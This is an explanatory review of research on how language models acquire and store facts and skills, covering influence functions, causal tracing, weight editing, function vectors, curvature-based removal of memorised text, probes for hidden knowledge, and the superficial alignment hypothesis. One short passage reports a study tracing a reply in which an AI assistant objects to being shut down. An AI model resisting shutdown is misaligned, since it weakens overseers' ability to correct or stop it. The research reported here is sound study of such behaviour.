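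The Hessian of a real model is too large to calculate exactly. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single lowest point, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix that always has an inverse. The resulting scores estimate the effect of small adjustments near the finished weights, and the researchers expect them to miss larger reorganisations during training.

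They approximate that matrix with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 34 million in total. EK-FAC covers only the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. It leaves out attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

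### A mountain and a slope

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how pretraining text affects answers to factual and mathematical questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens from the pretraining text that the models share. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions were slope problems that both models received. The other 20 were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one.

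For one factual question, Ruis and colleagues asked the smaller model for the world's tallest mountain and its height. It answered Mount Everest and 29,029 feet. They calculated the gradient of that whole answer's log-probability and multiplied it by the approximate inverse Hessian. They then combined the result with the gradient of each of the 5 million documents to score each document, and ranked the documents by score. Documents containing the answer came 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th. The top one was a list of trivia questions that included this question and its answer.

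The same steps apply to slope problems. Asked about the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model wrote out the two differences, −19 and 19, and got a slope of −1. The gradient again covers the whole written solution. Documents showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. They included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and a multiple-choice question about the same formula.

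Over all the questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning, the researchers found the answer to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. (The paper gives the first figure as 7.4%, although two out of 40 is 5%.)

They also tested whether the same documents influence the answers to different questions, by correlating the 5 million scores for one question with those for another. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern, and 0 would mean no relation. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 for pairs of slope problems and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums. The trivia list was in the top ten for only four of the 40 factual questions, including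 one about the largest ocean, which the list also covers.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve these reasoning problems by applying a procedure learned from documents that carry out similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving solutions. Single documents also usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

### How strong the contrast is

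Similar wording could produce similar scores without any shared procedure. To check this, the researchers wrote control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, that question's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real slope problems, so a shared topic is not enough to produce similar scores.

Layout also affects the correlations, however. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same result but different line breaks had 0.55. Even the questions about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks. For each kind of problem, Ruis and colleagues therefore counted the pairs whose correlation was higher than any between a problem of that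 kind and an unrelated question. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope problems met this test, but only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations did. They attribute the correlations between linear equations mainly to superficial similarities.

The comparison with facts is also uneven, because the 20 slope problems are one question with different numbers, while the factual questions are about unrelated subjects. Twenty questions about capital cities would be a fairer match, and they might well share influential documents, such as lists of capitals.

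The missing answers are weaker evidence than they look, because a document can only rank highly if it is in the sample. Outside the top 500, a search of part of the sample found answers to just three steps of the slope and equation problems, so there was little to retrieve. The sums are a better test, since the search found steps for 13 of the 20. An appendix reports how many of the documents known to contain an answer made it into the top 0.02%:

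| Model and type of answer | Documents found | In the top 0.02% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, facts | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| Smaller model, single reasoning steps | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Larger model, facts | 17 | 15 | 88% |
| Larger model, single reasoning steps | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The search was most thorough at the top of the rankings, so all four shares are probably too high. The share for facts is still larger, but the gap is much smaller than 55% to 5%.

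Another difficulty is that "procedural" can cover both stating a formula and applying it. Many of the written solutions recite the slope formula before using it, and the score covers both the recitation and the arithmetic. A document that states the formula could make the recitation more probable without improving the model's subtraction. In the terms of the paired tests, the model would have learned a fact about a procedure, not the skill. The correlations show that solutions to similar problems draw on similar text, but they can't show how much of that text taught the model to calculate.

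Ruis and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models retrieve their solutions from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, since the sample did contain clearly relevant documents with high scores. Their evidence is limited to three kinds of problem, which they chose because the models solved at least 80% of the problems in each.

### A difference in source, not in storage

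If the results hold, facts and procedures come from different kinds of documents. The Everest answer depends on documents that mention Everest, and the slope calculation depends on documents that show how to find any slope. The results don't show whether the model stores facts and procedures in different places. An influence score adds up effects across all the feed-forward weights, so the trivia list and the JavaScript function could get their scores by changing the same weights, and a single document that teaches a fact and a method could change different weights for each.

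Influence functions can give a separate score for each layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers, with the more abstract connections in the middle layers. Finding where a particular fact is stored in the weights requires other methods.

### Whether the scores find the right documents

Retraining is the best check on an influence score. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training with 2,000 of them removed. Accuracy was 38% when the removed examples were those scored as most influential, compared with 57% when they were chosen at random. The scores therefore picked out examples that mattered. But this was fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the same check on pretraining would take far more compute.

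Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such a check on pretraining with much smaller models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that link the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Among facts with enough support in the text, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. For each of the 261 facts that only the first model had learned, they then examined the ten most influential sentences. With K-FAC, a method closely related to EK-FAC, 19% of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

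So facts, too, may depend on text that never states them, or the scores are partly wrong. Either explanation weakens the contrast between facts drawn from specific documents and procedures drawn from general ones. Ruis and colleagues' results are not directly comparable, because they used 512-token passages, which are more likely than single sentences to contain a whole fact. But Grosse and colleagues found that even a passage containing the whole fact has almost no influence if the words related to the answer come before those related to the question.

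In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the functions were invented, the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents were among its top 50. A plain word-matching search did well throughout, though the functions' unique names made its task easier.

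They trace much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token the probability p, that token's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 1 − p. A token with a probability of 99% therefore keeps a hundredth of its weight, even if it states the fact. Removing this factor and scoring each document by its ten or so strongest tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

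This might also explain part of the result on arithmetic. A model that can subtract will predict the 2 in "5 − 3 = 2" with near certainty, so a document containing that step would get almost no credit for it. The answers could then be missing from the top of the ranking because the model already predicts them so confidently. Yu and colleagues did not test arithmetic, so this is only a possibility. Rerunning the original analysis with the corrected loss would check it.

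Findings about model size also appear to conflict. For the 36 questions that Ruis and colleagues put to both models, the two models' scores had an average correlation of just 0.02. But Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) that data affects small and large models in much the same way. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten datasets, and the datasets that helped one generally helped the other, though agreement was weaker on TriviaQA, a test of facts.

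The two findings are compatible if models of different sizes need the same kind of text but not the same documents. The slope problems suggest this. Of the 20 documents that showed how to calculate a slope, 18 ranked in the top 100 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one, so at least six ranked there for both. It would still be unwise to infer much from the rank of any single document.

An experiment that controlled the training text gives stronger support to the conclusion about procedures. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, with mathematical problems. The resulting model could solve more complex problems than any of those inserted, including one that took 11 steps, so it could not have copied these solutions from the inserted text.

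### Fine-tuning and concepts

Ruis and colleagues took the answers from fine-tuned models but the document gradients from the base models, and they scored no fine-tuning data. Their results therefore don't show which examples teach a model to refuse, or whether such examples alter stored facts. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning examples, but for mathematics and programming. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It also reports that, in a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights, leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

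Conceptual knowledge has had the least attention. Grosse and colleagues came close to studying it when they traced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, they shared a theme with it, and one described a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that larger models connect texts by meaning, but a shared theme doesn't show that a model has learned a concept it can apply.

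Yu and colleagues' second task is closer. Its documents taught invented rules for sorting a category of objects, such as vehicles, into two queues by a single attribute, such as whether the vehicle had stalled. The test questions used new objects from the same category, so the model had to apply the rule. With the standard loss, none of the gradient-based methods found more than 32% of the right documents. The correction helped, but the rules remained harder to trace than the functions.

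Real concepts are likely to be even harder to trace. An invented rule comes from a known set of documents, whereas thousands of pages touch on why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and many of them never mention vapour pressure.

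## Finding facts and skills inside the network

Influence scores link an answer to training documents, but they don't show which parts of the network produced it. Researchers look for those parts by interfering with the network while it runs, or by changing its weights, and observing which answers change.

### Copying a hidden state between sentences

*Causal tracing* compares two runs of the same model. Take the sentences "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lima is in France", each followed by "This statement is". A model that knows both cities completes the first with "true" and the second with "false". The researcher then proceeds as follows:

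1. Run the model on both sentences and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run the false sentence again, but replace one hidden state, for example that of "Lima" at layer 10, with the state of "Lyon" saved from the true sentence.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from there, and record whether the answer flips to "true".
4. Repeat this for every token and layer.

A copied state often shifts the probabilities without flipping the answer, so it helps to measure the shift. Let d be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". The effect of copying a state is

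effect = (d after copying − d for the false sentence) / (d for the true sentence − d for the false sentence)

If d is 3 for the true sentence, −3 for the false one and 1.5 after copying, the effect is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75.

Copying the city's token before the first layer always gives an effect of 1, because the sentences differ nowhere else and the runs become identical. Copying the last token's state after the last layer also always gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. The informative results come from the layers in between. If copying "Lyon" stops having an effect at layer 15, the later tokens already contain the information the model uses from it.

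If the answer flips, it depends on something in the copied state. This could be the fact that Lyon is in France, or only the identity of the city, which later layers use to look up the country. Tracing therefore shows the route information takes to the answer, and repeating it after tuning shows whether that route has changed. Researchers still have to infer where in the weights the fact is stored.

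### Facts in the feed-forward layers

Early work on storage concentrated on the feed-forward part of each layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that it works like a lookup table. In simplified form, it takes a hidden state h and computes

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

Each *key* kᵢ is a list of weights that makes mᵢ large when h matches a certain pattern. The layer then adds the matching *value* vᵢ to the hidden state. A key that responds to Lyon could have a value that makes "France" more probable. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for individual entries mᵢ that correspond to particular facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*.

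Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) combined tracing with editing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They disturbed the tokens that name the subject of a fact, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one hidden state at a time. States at the subject's last token in the middle layers had a large effect, which the researchers attributed to the feed-forward weights there. They then edited those weights. If a matrix W receives the key k for a subject, the simplest edit that makes it return a new value v is

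W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, while any input at right angles to k gives the same result as before. The full formula also accounts for other inputs the layer usually receives, to limit side effects. After such an edit, a model can generate text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit, even though the success of these edits had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. One possible reason is that all the layers add to the same hidden state, so a strong change in any of several layers can override what the others contribute. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control an answer, but it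 is poor evidence that they stored the fact before the edit.

### A compact signal for a task

For skills, the closest counterpart to an edited fact is a *function vector*, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the internal signal that represents this task.

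A function vector is built from the outputs of *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes how to build one. First, the researcher averages each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task. The researcher then runs the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which no longer demonstrate the task. During these runs, the researcher replaces one head's output with its saved average and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. If the probability of "late" rises from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the highest-scoring heads.

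When Todd and colleagues added this vector to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples, such as "early:", the model carried out the task. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and also occurred in ordinary prose. Adding two vectors together could, to some extent, trigger a combined task.

However, a function vector doesn't contain the skill itself. It is an average over prompts about other words, so it holds no information about "early" or "late", and the pairing of the two must come from elsewhere in the network. Likewise, a vector for naming capitals would contain no capitals. Function vectors are therefore evidence that a model represents *which* task to do separately from the knowledge needed to do it. This fits the paired tests in which a reminder improved performance, since a model can have a skill and fail to select it. Function vectors don't show that skills and facts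 are stored separately.

The method also has practical limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tended to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer, and that attempts to use them on Google's Gemma 3 models failed. As with edited facts, several places in the network can control the same behaviour, so more than one set of heads can produce a working vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task departs from what ordinary text would predict. On one task, this method and the original one agreed on only two heads out of ten, yet the better vector from each set reached the same score, 0.40.

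### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted weights by how widely the model uses them, rather than looking for the location of one fact or task. They then removed the narrowly used weights and compared the damage to different abilities.

They sorted the weights by curvature, which the Hessian describes in influence functions. Curvature is high in any direction where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Each memorised passage has high curvature in its own direction, because a slight change there makes the model lose the exact wording. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 100 in a direction that matters to no other passage. Averaged over all 1,000, the curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage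 has an average of 1, ten times as much. High average curvature therefore marks directions that many passages share, and the directions specific to single memorised passages have low average curvature.

Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature by running about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and applying K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC gives a set of directions for the inputs, with strengths μⱼ, and a set for the gradients at the output, with strengths λᵢ. Each pairing of an input direction with a gradient direction defines one component of the matrix, with curvature λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total and set the rest to zero. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has λ values of 3 and 1 and μ values of 4 and 1, its four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total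 of 20, so the edit removes the other three.

They edited feed-forward weights in three of the model's 32 layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit, and the share of the original score that remained.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Multi-step sums | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
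| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

In the two trivia rows, the edited model was nearly as good as the original at finding an answer on a page but noticeably worse at recalling one. For a selection of their benchmarks, Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 74–86% on recall of facts and 66–74% on mathematics. Multi-step sums, at 40%, fall well below the range for mathematics.

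The damage to arithmetic could be quite specific. In one word problem, the edited model could still plan the solution but made a mistake in the final sum. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models followed the same steps and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. When adding up all the sheep, the original model got 260, while the edited one got 220.

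The edit hurt arithmetic much more than logic, though both are skills. It also hurt some facts far more than others. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. The more common relations tended to suffer least, although the researchers ranked them by frequency using an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. The edit therefore seems to separate abilities that depend on narrowly used weights from those that depend on widely shared ones, rather than facts from skills. Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic belongs with the first group. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that other tasks seldom use.

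Some of the reasoning tests were also too hard for the original model, so they could not reveal damage from the edit. That model scored 35% on tracking three shuffled objects, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, so the edited model's 37% is not evidence that an ability survived.

### Whether the damage runs both ways

An edit that damages one ability much more than another doesn't establish that the two are separate. If recall and arithmetic are more fragile than logic, almost any edit will hurt them more. Neuropsychologists look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses only the first ability and another loses only the second. The patient HM, who got better at tracing a star but could not form memories of new facts, shows only half of this pattern.

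Merullo and colleagues removed only the low-curvature components, so their main experiment also tests the separation between recall and logic in only one direction. Removing the high-curvature components would test the other direction, but nearly all text depends on them, so recall would probably suffer along with logic.

Their results do include a second kind of edit, though. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns from examples of memorised text which individual weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of training passages to 6% and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the curvature edit did. The two edits damaged different tasks:

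| Task | Change after curvature edit (points) | Change after BalancedSubnet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step sums | −17.6 | −2.0 |
| Trivia from memory | −13.2 | −1.4 |
| Counting objects | −22.8 | −16.8 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 0.0 | −13.2 |
| Judging the order of adjectives | −4.4 | −18.4 |
| Judging whether sentences about sport are plausible | −0.8 | −17.6 |

BalancedSubnet left arithmetic and recall almost intact, so they are evidently not just the first abilities to fail after any damage. It also harmed tasks that the other kind of damage spared, as a double dissociation requires. But those tasks have little in common, and BalancedSubnet left logical deduction about three objects unchanged. It also often made the model write "measure measure measure" when continuing a text, so some of the failures may be broken output rather than lost ability. The results are decent evidence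 that arithmetic and recall can fail while logic survives, but weak evidence of the reverse.

The edit may not have destroyed the memorised text either. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed it, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A researcher can also ask whether a network holds an answer that its output doesn't give, without knowing where the answer is stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put this on a formal footing in *Inside-Out*. A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, because the reply depends on the wording of the question and on chance. They instead collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and define the model's knowledge K as

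K = the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one has the higher score

The definition works with any score, so the same candidates can yield an internal and an external measure of knowledge. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processed the question and the answer. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal K is significantly higher than the best external one.

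One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores are from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
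| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the score is the model's probability of generating an answer, "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three pairs are ranked correctly. When the model judges the answers instead, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. A tie doesn't count, so five pairs are ranked correctly. The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, which gives a K of 1.

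However, the probe's highest score is only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 applied to each answer separately would reject all six. Gekhman and colleagues have a good reason to rank answers to the same question, since a model can detect that an answer is doubtful without encoding the right one. But a perfect K doesn't mean that the probe was confident, as "Volvo" scored just 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

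### How large the hidden part is

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered four relations whose answers are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe had a higher K than every external score for every model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score.

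The 40% gap is relative. For example, an internal K of 0.84 would be 40% higher than an external K of 0.60, a difference of 24 percentage points. The gap varied widely between models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small partly because it was good at judging answers when asked, which the definition counts as external knowledge.

A larger gap didn't mean the probe improved accuracy more. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama but only from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma. Often, the right answer was not among the samples. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt would show up at least once in about 95% of such runs, so these answers must usually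 be rarer than that.

The probe can't have learned these facts from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriage, they also made sure no couple appeared in both sets with the names reversed. No simple formula could work out an author or a spouse from unrelated examples, so the information very probably comes from the model.

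A smaller doubt is that the probe may have learned to favour the way the database writes names, such as "Volvo Buses" instead of "Volvo". The correct answers used to train the probe all matched a database entry exactly, and the answers the researchers added to the test came from the same database. Repeating the test with facts the models could not have learned, such as details of books published after their training, would show how much this affects the results.

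### Facts that a model can state in the right context

Probes need access to a model's internals, which developers of the most capable models rarely allow. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measure unexpressed facts using only the model's output in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words. They counted the fact as *encoded* if, in more than half of eight attempts, the model correctly completed the statement or correctly answered a question placed after the same text. They counted it as *known* only if the model also passed four questions without that text, two about each half of the fact.

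GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the 13 models in the study had encoded but could not recall directly.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the text, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of the first two 99% of the time and all four of the others 66% of the time. The definitions alone would then produce a gap of 33 points.

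Other results are harder to explain this way. The best models encoded rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but recall of the two often differed by more than 25 points. Models were also worse at questions that reversed a fact, such as naming the band that played its first concert at a given club, yet they recognised the right answer among four options just as well. Both results suggest that the models had stored the facts but had trouble retrieving them.

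The facts that reasoning recovers may include some that the model works out rather than remembers, so Calderon and colleagues measure encoding without reasoning. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) shows how easily working out an answer can be confused with remembering it. Wang and Zhu claim in the subtitle that models know the answer before they can say it. They stopped Qwen3-32B after a tenth of its reasoning on mathematics problems. When forced to answer at that point, it was right on 34% of them, but when allowed to continue freely, it usually reached the right answer on at least 70%. One problem applies the function f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and takes the square root, which gives 256. The forced answer was 4, the result after two applications. The model had apparently not finished the calculation, so it had no stored answer to give.

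### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) claim in *Interpretability without actionability* that a language model had knowledge of clinical hazards that it did not express. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had classified 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. The model's output identified 65 of the hazards (45.1%), while a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

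The subtraction is unsound because the figures measure different things. The 98.2% is an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%. The 45.1% is a *sensitivity*, the share of hazards that the model flagged, which depends on how readily it flags cases. If a classifier gave every hazard a score of 0.4 and every benign case 0.1, its AUROC would be 100%, but its sensitivity would be zero if the threshold for flagging were 0.5. A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% even though it couldn't tell hazardous messages from benign ones.

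Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while the model's output was right on 281 of 400, or 70%. Some of this 26-point gap is unrelated to hidden knowledge.

One cause is how the researchers scored the output. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as missed if it found none, so it overlooked replies that recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. Another 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, for which calling a doctor may not be the right advice. The probe learned from the physicians' labels that these cases counted as hazards, whereas the model had to infer this from a general instruction.

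The probe could also have scored well by recognising where each case came from. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases for the study, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real messages, and 6% of those were hazardous. A probe that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would be right on 320 cases, or 80%, with an AUROC of about 83%. It would be more accurate than the model's own output without using any medical knowledge.

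The probe's results at different depths also suggest that much of its 98.2% AUROC may come from vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and symptoms, or from differences in style between the sources. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first of the network's 28 layers, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words, and the later layers added less than two points.

### Trying to correct the output

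Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model use the information the probe had found. They averaged the hidden states for the 65 hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for the 79 it had missed, and added the resulting direction to the hidden state while the model wrote its reply. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 hits, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80.

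The improvement is hard to interpret without a control. At low strength, the direction corrected five misses and lost five hits, while a random direction of the same size corrected seven and lost seven. At medium strength, the direction produced a net gain of 10 hits, while a random one produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the highest strength. They also report changes only among the hazards, and a model pushed towards raising the alarm might also flag many more benign messages.

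Their other methods did worse. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks hidden states into many features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Raising the 20 strongest changed no answers. In Steerling-8B, a model built to work through concepts that people can read and adjust, the best setting for hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 hits. Changing random concepts had about the same effect.

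Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly complete knowledge of the hazards but that current methods can't reliably use it to improve the model's answers. A simpler explanation fits the failures equally well. The probe may rely mainly on vocabulary and style, in which case the model may never have recognised many of these messages as dangerous, and interventions would have little knowledge to use.

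### Information that the model does not use

The clinical study illustrates the general objection that probes may find information the model doesn't use. A probe could probably tell from Qwen's hidden states whether a physician or a patient wrote a message, but that wouldn't mean that authorship affects the model's advice. Training a second probe on random labels, the control described earlier, doesn't answer this objection. It shows how much a probe can learn by memorising its own examples, but authorship is a real pattern in the data, so a probe will find it without memorising.

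Researchers can rule out some of these shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the words alone to see how much the hidden states add, and by training the probe on cases from one source and testing it on another. If the clinical probe were trained on the physician-written cases and still recognised hazards in the real messages, style could not explain its success, although the real messages contain only 12 hazards, too few for a precise estimate. Gekhman and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the topic and style of the question can't favour one answer over another.

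Showing that the model uses the information requires changing its hidden states and observing the effect. Researchers can remove the probe's direction from the hidden states. If the model relies on that direction, its answers on the topic should get worse, while answers on other topics should stay the same. Researchers can also add the direction and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, including at high strengths, where almost any disturbance will change some answers. Causal tracing similarly intervenes on a whole hidden state, but this is less specific because the state carries much more than the property of interest.

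A negative result is less decisive than a positive one. Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the 20 features had no effect because later layers compensated, which could happen even if the model normally uses those features. The researchers may also have intervened at the wrong layer, or along a direction that captures only part of what the model uses.

Researchers can sometimes check for a fact more directly by finding a prompt that makes the model state it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such prompts may exist for much of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If Gemma named Volvo Buses when given a paragraph about Swedish coaches that didn't mention the manufacturer, the model would have used the information itself, and the result would no longer depend on a probe.

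## How much post-training adds to what a model already knows

Post-training may bring out a base model's knowledge much as a well-chosen prompt does. To test this, researchers have tried to measure how much post-training adds.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when replying to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, most of them from web forums and how-to articles. Human judges rated the resulting model's replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The judges also tended to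 prefer its replies to those of a LLaMA 65B model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model rejecting a harmful request. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, so it presumably learned most of that during pretraining.

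However, human preference is a poor test of ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths word problems with worked solutions. On new problems, the first copy scored 14.7% and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the first copy's answers better in 84.4% of comparisons and the second copy's better in 0.24%.

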